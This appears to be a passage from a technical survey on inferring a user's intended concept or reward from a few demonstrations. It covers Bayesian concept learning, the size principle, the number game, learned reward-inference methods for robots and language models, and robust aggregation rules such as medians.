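The design of the system can determine which sampling assumption is closer to the truth. A user who uploads favourite pictures is roughly drawing from the concept. FALCON picks most of the pictures that the user judges, which is closer to weak sampling. If many of the pictures the user marks as good are dark, that may be only because the program showed dark pictures. The pictures the user rejects are then the ones that rule out broad concepts.

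We can also mix the two assumptions. Suppose each example comes from the concept with probability $\theta$, and otherwise from the whole range of 1 to 100, in which case it fits the concept only by chance. The likelihood of an example inside the concept is then $\theta/|C|+(1-\theta)/100$. The table gives the odds in favour of "powers of two" over "even numbers".

| Share drawn from the concept | {2, 8} | {2, 8, 16, 64} |
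|---|---|---|
| All | 69 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Half | 35 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |
| One in ten | 5 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A little strong sampling is enough to make four examples informative. But this mixture still treats the examples as independent, which they often aren't when a user picks them for convenience. For example, a writer might give a language model six formal emails from a work folder. If half of the emails the writer would accept are formal, these six favour "formal emails only" by 64 to 1. But if the folder contains nothing informal, the six emails mainly show where the writer looked. The size principle would then make the inferred concept too narrow, and a seventh email from the same folder would increase the system's confidence in that concept.

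Users may also choose examples deliberately to teach a concept. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) defines a good example in Bayesian terms, as one that is much more likely under the intended concept than under the alternatives. The number 8 is a poor example of an even number because it is more likely if the concept is powers of two. A teacher would rather show 14 or 90. If a helpful teacher shows 2, 8, 16 and 64, the odds against "even numbers" are therefore higher than 4,800 to 1.

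The spread of the demonstrations also means something different when the user chose them to teach. The two most useful examples of a range are its endpoints, so a learner who knows that the user is teaching can infer that the range ends at the outermost examples, while a learner who assumes the examples were drawn at random has to allow for the range extending somewhat beyond them.

### An example outside the concept

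Suppose the user means to type 2, 8, 16 and 64 but types 62 instead of 64. "Powers of two" doesn't contain 62, so its likelihood drops to zero and stays there however many correct examples follow, and "even numbers" is inferred instead.

A noise term repairs this. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, use a model in which each example comes from the concept with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise from anywhere between 1 and 100:

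$$P(g_i\mid C)=\begin{cases}\alpha/|C|+(1-\alpha)/100 & \text{if } g_i\in C\\ (1-\alpha)/100 & \text{if } g_i\notin C.\end{cases}$$

The model fit people's answers best with a noise rate $1-\alpha$ of 15%. At that rate, "powers of two" beats "even numbers" by about 38 to 1 despite the 62, which is not a power of two. At a noise rate of 1% it leads by only about 3 to 1, and at 0.1% "even numbers" leads by about 3.5 to 1. So the designer's estimate of how often users make mistakes can determine which concept wins.

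This kind of noise suits a stray example but not the careless editor who wanted a brightness near 5. None of the editor's four photographs is close to 5, so the model would have to treat each one as a stray example. Gaussian noise around a single target describes the editor better.

### Similarity rules from psychology

Psychologists have tested the Bayesian approach against rules that closely resemble those for combining distances. In a typical experiment, people learn that chimps and squirrels can catch a made-up disease, then judge how likely it is that horses can catch it too. *Maximum similarity* scores horses by their similarity to the most similar example, like the nearest-example rule. *Summed similarity* adds their similarities to all the examples, as exemplar models of categories do.

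Maximum similarity alone misses the effect of spread. People rate horses as more similar to gorillas than to chimps or squirrels. Yet a disease that affects chimps and squirrels seems more likely to affect horses than one that affects chimps and gorillas, because it apparently affects very different mammals. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues therefore proposed the *similarity-coverage model*. With $s$ for similarity, the strength of the inference to $x$ is

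$$\lambda\max_i s(g_i,x)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{y}\max_i s(g_i,y),$$

where $y$ runs over all the mammals in the study. The second term is large when every mammal resembles at least one of the examples. Osherson's group also considered a version with summed similarity.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, compared both versions with a Bayesian model. To get a list of concepts, they grouped ten mammals into a tree based on people's similarity judgements. The tree had 19 groups, from single species to all ten mammals. They added every combination of two or three groups, since a disease may affect two unrelated kinds of animal. The prior penalizes each additional group, and the likelihood follows the size principle.

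In one dataset from Osherson's group, people ranked 45 sets of three mammals by how strongly each set suggested that all mammals had some property. The correlation with these rankings was 0.94 for the Bayesian model, 0.87 for the version with maximum similarity and −0.33 for the version with summed similarity. The last correlation is probably negative because summing gives three similar animals a high score by counting their resemblance to the same neighbours three times. The Bayesian model again did slightly better than maximum similarity on inferences about horses.

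The gap between the two leading models is small, so Sanjana and Tenenbaum ran a further experiment on a point where they disagree. They asked 24 people to imagine training as vets and to judge whether horses could catch a disease found in one chimp or in three chimps. Maximum similarity predicts the same judgment in both cases. The size principle predicts less generalization from three chimps, because a disease that affected many species would be unlikely to turn up in chimps three times in a row. People did generalize less, and the same was true for cows, mice, dolphins and elephants. The effect was small but statistically significant.

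The Bayesian model's success depended heavily on its list of concepts. Its predictions became much worse when Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced the groups with the animals' true evolutionary tree, or with groups based on which words occur together in text. A list of concepts built by clustering a ready-made embedding could therefore work poorly too.

### The four photographs again

If the list includes combinations of groups, it can include a user with two looks in mind. For the earlier photographs with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10, counting whole values only, "any brightness" covers 11 values, "0 to 2 or 8 to 10" covers six, and a concept made up of just the four values shown covers four. The two looks therefore make these photographs $(11/6)^4\approx 11$ times as likely as "any brightness" does, and the four separate values make them $(11/4)^4\approx 57$ times as likely.

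The prior has to offset this preference for small concepts made of many pieces. If each additional piece multiplies the prior by $r$, the most probable concept is "any brightness" at $r=0.05$, the two looks at $r=0.2$, and the four separate values at $r=0.5$. Four photographs are too few to override the designer's choice of $r$, so the original ambiguity remains. But $r$ is easier for the designer to interpret than an exponent or the width of a Gaussian.

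### Do people follow the size principle?

Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for the principle in similarity judgements. They modelled similarity as a weighted sum of shared features. If the size principle holds and all features are about equally plausible beforehand, a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of items that have it. Two birds that share a rare feature should then seem more alike than two that share a common one.

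The correlation between the logarithm of a feature's weight and the logarithm of its size was negative in nearly every dataset. It averaged −0.43 over 15 categories of words such as tools and birds, −0.63 over 17 smaller datasets, and −0.42 over five sets of photographs with features from a neural network. The −0.63 average is weaker evidence than it looks because most features in those datasets received a weight of zero. One set of fish had a correlation of −1.00 based on only two features, and a correlation between two points is always perfect because they lie on a straight line.

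These results also test only part of the principle. They show that narrow features count for more when people compare two items, but not that the preference grows with each further example or that people assume strong sampling. Peterson and Griffiths cite an earlier derivation by Navarro and Perfors in which the same inverse relationship appears without random sampling, because people learn features that group similar things together.

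In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested the sampling assumption more directly. People followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. Even then, they didn't follow it consistently.

A distance rule can also reproduce the effects of number and spread if its scale adjusts to the examples. In *Self-organizing maps and generalization*, Gliozzi and Plunkett (2018) used small neural networks whose units move towards the examples during training. They measured a candidate's distance from the nearest unit representing the category, then divided it by the largest distance between any example and its nearest unit. With six examples between 50 and 60 instead of two, the units fitted the examples more closely, so the divisor shrank and the network generalized less beyond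 the range. With examples at 30 and 60 instead of 50 and 60, the fit was looser and the network generalized more.

These effects don't prove that people do Bayesian inference. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that the Bayesian account complements similarity-based explanations rather than replacing them. The mammal study fits that view, since its list of concepts came from similarity judgements. Under either account, a reward model with a fixed distance scale ignores evidence people use at least some of the time.

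### People and language models in the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn compared people with language models on 255 sets of one to four numbers. At least nine people had judged each candidate from 1 to 100 in an existing dataset, and Bazigaran and Sohn asked OpenAI's o1-mini the same questions ten times. Their Bayesian model's list included mathematical rules and every range of consecutive numbers. They removed parts of the model to see which mattered. The table gives the average difference between the model's answers and those of people or o1-mini, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

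| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Averaging over concepts mattered a great deal for matching people's answers, and the size principle mattered much less. Using only the most probable concept raised the difference between the model's answers and people's from 0.36 to 0.60. The version without the size principle came slightly closer to people's answers than the full model with standard settings. Each set had at most four examples, which limited the effect the principle could have, but the result is still only weak support for it.

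Given a single number such as 15, people accepted nearby numbers and also multiples of 5. The language model mostly accepted only 15. The version that keeps only the concept with the highest likelihood behaves the same way, because the smallest concept that contains 15 is the range from 15 to 15. With four examples, o1-mini matched the full model about as well as people did.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalized less systematically than o1-mini. All four models date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. The results still illustrate a risk for any system that looks for the single best explanation of one demonstration, because that explanation may be that the user wants an exact copy.

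### From numbers to robot tasks

Number concepts are easy to list and to count. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Generalization* that most Bayesian concept learners have worked only in small, abstract settings like this. But nobody can list every task a person might be demonstrating to a robot, or count the ways to carry out each one.

Zandonati and colleagues avoid both problems in Rational Inverse Reasoning. A vision-language model takes one to three demonstrations and proposes explanations written as short Python programs. One program might have the robot put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. For each program, a planner estimates how likely the demonstrations would be if that program were what the person intended. The model then uses these scores and details of what went wrong to propose better programs.

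Part of the score has the same effect as the size principle. Suppose the person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright. The planner generates many efficient ways of getting the mug onto the coaster and measures what share of them also keep it upright. If the share is one in ten, one demonstration with an upright mug favours the stricter explanation, that the mug must stay upright, by 10 to 1. Three such demonstrations favour it by 1,000 to 1. For a task with several requirements, the system adds them one at a time and multiplies the shares, so it never has to count all possible movements.

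The planner also accounts for what the person could have done instead. A detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. A distance to the recorded path is the same whether or not such a route existed, so it can't be used to make this distinction.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks in which an agent rearranges shapes on a table. They compared it with the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. The figures are success rates in new scenes.

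| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with conditions, counting or filtering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate when the planner scored the explanations, but added only about four percentage points when it didn't. The vision-language model could apparently propose explanations but made little use of the extra demonstrations to choose among them. Because the comparison removes the whole score, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from favouring specific explanations.

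On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, the method identified the intended program for three, whether it had one demonstration or three. The success rate in new scenes, not counting the physical robot's execution errors, rose from 42% with one demonstration to 57% with three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%, and the vision-language model never identified an intended program. Four tasks are too few for precise estimates, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

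Rational Inverse Reasoning lacks two safeguards that the number game has. If a demonstration does not meet a program's requirements, that program's likelihood is zero, with no noise term to allow for a person forgetting a step. The robot also acts on the most probable program and discards the rest. In the simulated tasks, the correct explanation was among the method's top five about as often as people's single answer was correct, so the discarded programs often included the right one. Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty over programs to make the teaching interactive.

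## Models trained to infer the concept from a set

With a combining rule, the designer must choose an exponent, and with Bayesian concept learning, they must supply a list of concepts and a prior. A designer who has many sets of examples with known concepts can instead learn both from data, by training a network to take a new set and predict what else belongs to it. Prototypical networks learn the embedding but still combine the examples by averaging. The methods in this section also learn the combining rule, or replace it with a search or a large pretrained model.

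A network trained like this learns which kinds of concept to expect, so its accuracy depends on how closely a new concept resembles those in training. Several of the methods also compress the whole set into one vector, as the centroid rule does. The centroid rule fails when a user has two concepts in mind, but a learned vector doesn't have to fail in the same way.

### A classifier that adapts to five images

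In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) build a classifier from five images of successful end states, such as a fork to the right of a plate. The classifier gives any new image a probability of success. Ordinary training on five successes wouldn't work, because a classifier that accepts everything fits them perfectly, so Xie and colleagues train the classifier's initial parameters.

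Write $f(o;\theta)$ for the classifier's output on image $o$, with $\theta$ for the network's parameters, and $L$ for the classification error. The classifier adapts to a new set with a step of gradient descent,

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{5}\nabla_\theta\, L\big(1,f(o_i;\theta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the 1 labels each image as a success. In training, the system takes five successes from a known task, makes this step, and tests the adapted classifier on other successes and failures of the same task. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the errors in that test. After many tasks, a step on successes alone produces a classifier that also rejects failures.

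The training data for a real robot that arranged objects covered 122 tasks, with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. For a simulated rope, the data covered 360 target shapes, and the successes for each shape varied in the rope's colour and its position on the table. The classifier could therefore learn to ignore both features, whereas five examples would rarely be enough to show that they don't matter. But if a user did care about colour, five pictures of a red rope probably wouldn't make the classifier strict about red, because colour had never mattered in training.

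Xie and colleagues compared the classifier with the nearest-example rule, using the same five images. They measured distance between raw pixels or between embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. In a simulated navigation task, agents trained with the classifier found the right object in 77.8% of trials, compared with 33.0% for pixel distance and 44.0% for embedding distance. In the rope task, the median error in the final shape was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel distance, 0.59 with embedding distance, and 0.16 with a reward based on the rope's true shape.

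This is a direct comparison between a learned method and a fixed rule, but both distances were weak. Pixel distance changes with every shift of the camera, and an autoencoder has to preserve details that don't matter to the task. A better embedding might have closed much of the gap.

The classifier also had errors that the agent could exploit during training. In most of the rope tasks with poor results, the agent earned a high reward without forming the right shape, even though the system gave a reward only when the predicted probability was above a threshold.

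The five images affect the classifier only through the sum of their gradients, so this method compresses the set into one vector. But the vector has an entry for every parameter in the network, so it can hold much more information than an average position. Xie and colleagues say a classifier could recognize either-or goals, but their experiments include none. When the robot had to do two things in a row, the user supplied a separate set of images for each.

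### Searching for the code behind the demonstrations

*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* infers a concept using a model that generates behaviour. The researchers first train this generator on recorded behaviour, pairing each piece with a code, the embedding of a short text description such as "walk". For a new concept, the user gives three to five demonstrations and no description. The method freezes the generator, starts from a random code, and adjusts it to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The generator then uses this code to produce similar behaviour in new situations.

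The generator is a diffusion model, which produces a trajectory by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Write $\epsilon(x,c)$ for its estimate of the noise in $x$ given code $c$, and $\epsilon(x)$ for its estimate without a code. The method can also search for $K$ codes at once, along with a weight $\omega_k$ for each:

$$\hat\epsilon(x)=\epsilon(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\big(\epsilon(x,c_k)-\epsilon(x)\big).$$

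Two codes gave higher accuracy than one in every group of tests. The table shows four of them.

| New concept | One code | Two codes |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of known spatial relations | 28% | 75% |
| New spatial relations | 49% | 77% |
| Combinations of known colours and shapes | 52% | 68% |
| Driving through a roundabout | 14% | 24% |

The two codes describe parts of one concept. If one code stands for "red" and the other for "bowl", the generator combines them and goes to a red bowl. A user who likes both dark pictures and bright ones needs the concepts joined by "or" instead of "and". The researchers didn't test demonstrations of different concepts in one set, so these results don't show whether the method would work for this user.

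The paper builds on an earlier method for images that shares its codes across all the images but gives each image its own weights, so dark photographs could use one code and bright ones another. In the version for behaviour, all the demonstrations share the same weights. Giving each demonstration its own weights would be a small change, and it might let different demonstrations use different codes.

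### Predicting the reward directly

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. One part encodes each trajectory, and a second pools the results into a single task vector. A third takes this vector and any state, and predicts the reward in that state. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and true reward, on tasks where the researchers know the true reward. For a new set of trajectories, the network computes the task vector once and can then use it to score any number of states.

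In the main tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point or carry an object to one. For each kind of task, the network trained on 1,280 versions with different target points. Every version had 100 trajectories and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues then trained a robot on the inferred reward and measured the share of the initial distance to the goal that it covered.

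The demonstrations don't have to be good, or even attempts at the task. In one test, the arm only gestured towards where the object should go. Robots trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way there on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods made no progress. A reward for staying close to the gestures would presumably fail too, because an empty hand at the goal would get the best score.

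The method also worked when demonstrators consistently aimed at the wrong point, such as the mirror image of the goal. Averaging can't correct a consistent error like this, or like that of a user whose screen is too bright. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell errors from preferences, but the training tasks avoid this limit because they include the true rewards. The correction works only if new users make the same kinds of error as the demonstrators in training.

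### What one vector can hold

Supervised Reward Inference passes all its information about the demonstrations through one task vector, which can still preserve a second concept. Suppose an encoder represents each of the four photographs by 11 numbers, one for each brightness from 0 to 10, with a 1 at the photograph's brightness and 0 elsewhere, and then adds the four lists. If the brightnesses are 0, 2, 8 and 10, the total has a 1 in each of those four positions, whereas four photographs at 5 give a single 4. Both sets have an average brightness of 5, but the total preserves the gap between 2 and 8 that the average loses.

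The shape of the reward also depends on how the system uses the vector. A reward that falls with distance from one point peaks only at that point, but a network that takes both the vector and the candidate as input can give high rewards in two separate regions.

Whether a model learns to infer the concept from a set of demonstrations depends on its training tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predicted reward approaches the *posterior mean*, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probability given the demonstrations. If every true reward is 1 or 0, the posterior mean is the probability that a candidate is acceptable, which Bayesian concept learning also computes. The prior probability of each concept is the share of training tasks that have it.

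Suppose that among the training users who gave photographs like these four, 30% accepted any brightness, 50% liked both a dark look and a bright look, and 20% wanted something near 5. An ideal network would give a reward of 0.8 to brightness 1 and 0.5 to brightness 5. If we remove the users who liked two looks from the training data, 60% of the remaining users accept any brightness and 40% want something near 5. The ideal network would then give 0.6 to brightness 1 and 1.0 to brightness 5, reversing their order even though the task vector's capacity is unchanged.

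The shape of the training rewards can also make the posterior mean highest between the possible goals. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be 10 cm left or right of a vase. If the true reward falls with squared distance from the goal, the average reward is highest at the vase. But if it is 1 within 2 cm of the goal and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.5 near each possible goal and 0 at the vase.

Schwarzer and colleagues took all the trajectories in each set from one reward function, so they didn't test a set with two concepts. Their proof covers only sets like those in training.

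### Averaging a language model's activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a language model that already exists and doesn't change its parameters. The input is a set of responses or pairs of responses, with labels for which ones meet a criterion, so it includes bad examples as well as good ones. The method runs the model on each example and records the activations of its attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the text. For each head $l$, it averages the activations $z_l$ over the $n$ examples:

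$$\mu_l=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_l^{(i)}.$$

A search then selects the heads most useful for judging the criterion. To score a new response, the system prompts the model to judge whether the response meets the criterion, replaces the activations of the selected heads with their averages, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

On RewardBench, a test in which the model picks the better of two responses, the method reached 77.2% accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The same model scored 72.0% without examples and 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt. The comparison with eight is somewhat unfair because the method had up to 130 examples, but it scored 76.1% with 12 examples. Fine-tuning the model on 130 examples gave 73.6%.

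The gain was much larger when one bias caused most of the errors. In one test, the researchers made the wrong answers longer. The unaided model picked the right answer 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% with eight examples in the prompt and 78.4% with averages from 80 examples.

This method is the closest of these methods to a centroid rule because, once the system has selected the heads, the examples affect the score only through their average activations. If half the examples favour short answers and half favour detailed ones, the average mixes the two, and the model hasn't been trained to treat that mixture as "either". The researchers didn't test this case directly, but they expect the method to do worse on broad categories such as mathematics, because a few examples can't cover both geometry and number theory, and better on well-defined ones such as safety.

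Their results only partly support this explanation. On tasks with images, accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 79.6% to 98.2% on safety and from 57.0% to 59.6% on mathematics. On text-only tasks, it rose by 2 percentage points on safety and by 8 on reasoning, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

### Rewriting the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to improve the description of a task. A vision-language model watches a robot and judges whether it has completed the task described. With a generic description, the model often judges the task complete too early, for example when the robot has picked up an object but still has to put it down. The method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the description until the model's judgements fit a few labelled demonstrations.

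A demonstration with $T$ frames provides $T$ clips, all starting at the beginning and each one frame longer than the last. Most of them show an unfinished task, so even successful demonstrations supply examples of failure. A second model receives the current instruction and some of the mistakes it led to, and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new one if it raises

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

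False positives are dangerous because training on a reward tends to produce behavior that triggers them, so the weight is small. In a task where the robot had to move a can, the original instruction accepted every clip of a completed attempt but also 26.1% of the incomplete ones. The best instruction found from three demonstrations accepted 68.8% of the completed attempts and none of the incomplete ones.

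In four simulated tasks, rewards from the new instructions raised the robot's success rate by up to 40%. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a success test the researchers had defined by hand.

Unlike a vector, an instruction can contain the word "or". But the formula barely penalizes an instruction for leaving out a rare concept. Suppose two demonstrations end with the can in a bin and one ends with it on a shelf, and each supplies the same number of finished clips. An instruction that recognizes only the bin misses a third of the finished clips, for a penalty of 0.0033. Rejecting an extra 0.4% of the unfinished clips would more than offset that. Gumbsch and colleagues tested only demonstrations of a single task, so they didn't encounter this problem.

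### Borrowing demonstrations of other tasks

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider a robot that has a few demonstrations of a new task and many of related tasks. It can practise only the new task. Their method, MPG, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns a reward with two parts.

The first part is a classifier $d$ that takes one demonstration and one step of behaviour, and estimates whether the step comes from an expert at the same task. Its positive training examples pair a demonstration with a step from another expert run of the task. The negative ones use steps from other tasks or from the robot's own attempts. The second part, $p(s)$, estimates how many steps the robot is from the nearest expert state. The full reward for an action $a_t$ that moves the robot from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

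$$R=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of progress. Because $p$ counts steps instead of measuring distance in an embedding, it can reward a necessary detour.

MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average over nine simulated tasks. That was 24.7 percentage points better than choosing the best of nine other methods separately for each task. An older method that trains a similar classifier, but doesn't update it while the robot practises, averaged 14.6%. Liu and Zhang attribute this low score to the robot exploiting the fixed classifier's errors.

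MPG draws one demonstration of the new task at random each time it computes $d$, rather than compressing them all into one vector. $p$ is zero at every state that appears in any of the demonstrations. Both $d$ and $p$ therefore behave like an "or" across the demonstrations. If the demonstrations of a task mixed two concepts, training would also count steps from one concept as correct when MPG drew a demonstration of the other. A robot could then follow either concept, but it could also switch between them halfway. Liu and Zhang varied the starting positions and object layout, but not the intended concept within a set.

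### Fitting one person's writing

DITTO, a method by Shaikh and colleagues, stores what it learns from a person's samples in a language model's parameters rather than in a single vector. In a user study, participants supplied demonstrations and then compared texts from five methods. DITTO had a win rate of 68.8%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 51.6% for putting the samples in a prompt, 46.9% for prompts the participants wrote themselves, and 27.3% for a model with no personal information. A model trained with DITTO can use a different style for each prompt if the prompts show which style is appropriate.

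*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Its method, TICL, keeps the person's samples in the prompt and adds the model's failed attempts, with explanations of what went wrong. TICL often beat DITTO by a significant margin, but these results are only partly evidence for the method, because Claude 3 Sonnet did well against DITTO even without samples. The researchers suspect that the model had seen some of the texts in one dataset during training.

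*PersRM-R1* (2025) works on the reward model instead. It generates more samples from a person's text, some by imitating the style on a new subject and others by replacing only five or six words with synonyms. This enlarges a small set of samples, but each new sample has the same style as its source text, so they can't reveal a second style the person didn't show.

Two newer reward models also take examples from the prompt, given as comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* infers a person's reward from these comparisons, while *Bayesian Preference Learning* also estimates how uncertain its prediction is.

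*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) both keep the comparisons separate but still assume a single concept. The first draws all the comparisons in a prompt from one type of person, and the second assumes that they reflect a shared criterion.

### How close the training tasks have to be

Supervised Reward Inference shows most clearly how much training data this approach needs. The table gives the share of the distance to the goal that the robot covered when the demonstrators circled a wrong point. Its columns are the number of labelled states per task.

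| Training tasks | Reaching, 100 states | Reaching, 10,000 states | Carrying, 100 states | Carrying, 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 81% | 2% | 50% |
| 320 | 78% | 89% | 22% | 71% |
| 1,280 | 86% | 93% | 61% | 78% |

These training tasks were about as close to the new one as possible, since they used the same robot and the same kind of movement and changed only the target point. Learning to reach well still took hundreds of tasks, and learning to carry took more. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes gave high rewards in the wrong places.

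MPG needed fewer related tasks, probably because it also learns from practice on the new task. In block stacking, its success rate rose when the number of related tasks went from two to four, but not from four to eight. In lever pulling, adding related tasks made almost no difference.

Performance can fall sharply when a concept differs more from the training data. The inverse generative method was trained on objects to the right of or above one another. In its main test, it averaged 82% on new spatial relations but 44% on arranging three objects in a circle. The researchers attribute the lower score to how far the circle is from the training concepts. Xie and colleagues' robot most often failed when unfamiliar objects were nearby.

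Demo2Reward and the activation method don't need a set of training tasks, because they rely on what a large model learned beforehand. That knowledge covers far more concepts, but a designer can't easily check whether it includes the one a particular user has in mind.

It is less clear how much these methods improve on a good fixed rule. Only Xie and colleagues compared their method directly with the nearest-example rule, and they used weak distances. Gumbsch and colleagues tested a reward based on the similarity between video embeddings. It led to no success on any of their four simulated tasks, but the embeddings came from an older video network. The tests of Supervised Reward Inference, the activation method and MPG didn't include a rule that combines distances to the demonstrations.

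Training is therefore most useful where records of similar users exist. A shop with thousands of past customers can learn how often people who like two dark lamps also like a bright one, which no choice of exponent in a distance rule can express. When a factory worker shows a robot an unusual task three times, no such records exist, and the designer can at least work out in advance how a distance rule will fail.

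## One faulty demonstration among good ones

Suppose a user wants dark photographs. They upload three with brightness 0, 1 and 2, and a fourth with brightness 10 by mistake. The user has only one concept in mind, so the system should ignore the fourth photograph when it scores candidates. The table shows how four rules score three candidates, where lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brightness 1 | Brightness 3 | Brightness 10 |
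|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to the centroid | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| Average distance | 2.75 | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| Median distance | 1 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The nearest-example rule can't reject a mistake, because every demonstration is at distance zero from itself. The centroid rule rejects the mistake at brightness 10, but the mistake moves the centroid to 3.25, so a picture at 3 ranks ahead of all three good examples. The average and median distances both rank 1 first, and the median leaves a larger gap between 1 and 10.

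### How much bad data a rule withstands

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the share of bad data it withstands before its result can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968. Brightness stops at 10 in our example, but many features have no upper limit. If the faulty demonstration were at 100, the centroid would move to 25.75. A single bad value can move an average any distance, however many good values there are, so an average has the worst possible breakdown point.

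The median of the four demonstrations is 1.5 whether the mistake is at 10 or 100. A median withstands errors in fewer than half of the demonstrations, which means one error among three or four demonstrations and two among five or six.

A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of our set leaves 1 and 2, which again gives 1.5. But if the user had made two mistakes and uploaded 0, 1, 10 and 10, the same rule would keep 1 and 10 and return 5.5. The designer has to guess how many mistakes there will be, and a higher guess means dropping more good examples.

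Taking the median of each number in the embeddings separately can give odd results. For (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), it gives (0,0,0), which isn't between them. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to the demonstrations. Here it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the centroid. The average-distance rule ranks the geometric median first among candidates, just as squared distance ranks the centroid first.

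In effect, each demonstration pulls the chosen point towards itself. Its pull on the centroid grows with distance, while its pull on the geometric median is the same at any distance. A minority of bad demonstrations therefore can't drag the geometric median arbitrarily far, because once it is far from the good ones, they all pull it back in nearly the same direction. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies this argument to combining the verdicts of several language models that judge an answer. With three judges, the geometric median withstands one bad judge but not two. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) disputes the exact share of bad points that older work says the median can withstand in small samples, but agrees that this share approaches one half in large ones.

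The scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. Moving the mistake from 10 to 100 adds 22.5 to the average distance of every candidate up to 10, so their order stays the same. But a reward that accepts candidates with an average distance below 3 would accept brightness 1 when the mistake is at 10 and reject every candidate when it is at 100. The median distance from 1 to the demonstrations is 1 in both cases, so a threshold on the median would give brightness 1 the same result.

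The same fix exists for sequences of behaviour. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) uses unsquared transport distances instead of the squared ones that define a barycentre, and proves that the resulting median has a breakdown point of about one half. Suppose a user guides a robot 10 cm to the left of a vase three times and, by mistake, 10 cm to the right of it once. The barycentre passes 5 cm to the left of the vase, while the Wasserstein median passes 10 cm to the left, as the user intended.

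A rule can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate. For example, a rule that ignores the demonstrations and always returns 5 can't break down. In an experiment in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020), the geometric median had a much larger error than an average that repeatedly adjusts the weight of each point. However, the reweighted average seems to withstand only about 28% bad data.

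### Tests with mislabelled pictures

In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) measured how much robust rules help when a system has only five examples of each class and some are mislabeled. The system had to sort small photographs into five classes. The table gives the percentage it sorted correctly.

| Rule | No errors | 1 of 5 wrong | 2 of 5 wrong | 2 of 5 wrong, both from the same class |
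|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | 55.9 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Centroid | 68.3 | 62.4 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Geometric median | 68.5 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Learned weighting | 68.5 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 |
| Centroid of the correct pictures | 68.2 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 |

The nearest-example rule started lowest, partly because the researchers had trained the embedding for averaging. It also lost 8.6 points when one picture was wrong, while the centroid lost 5.8.

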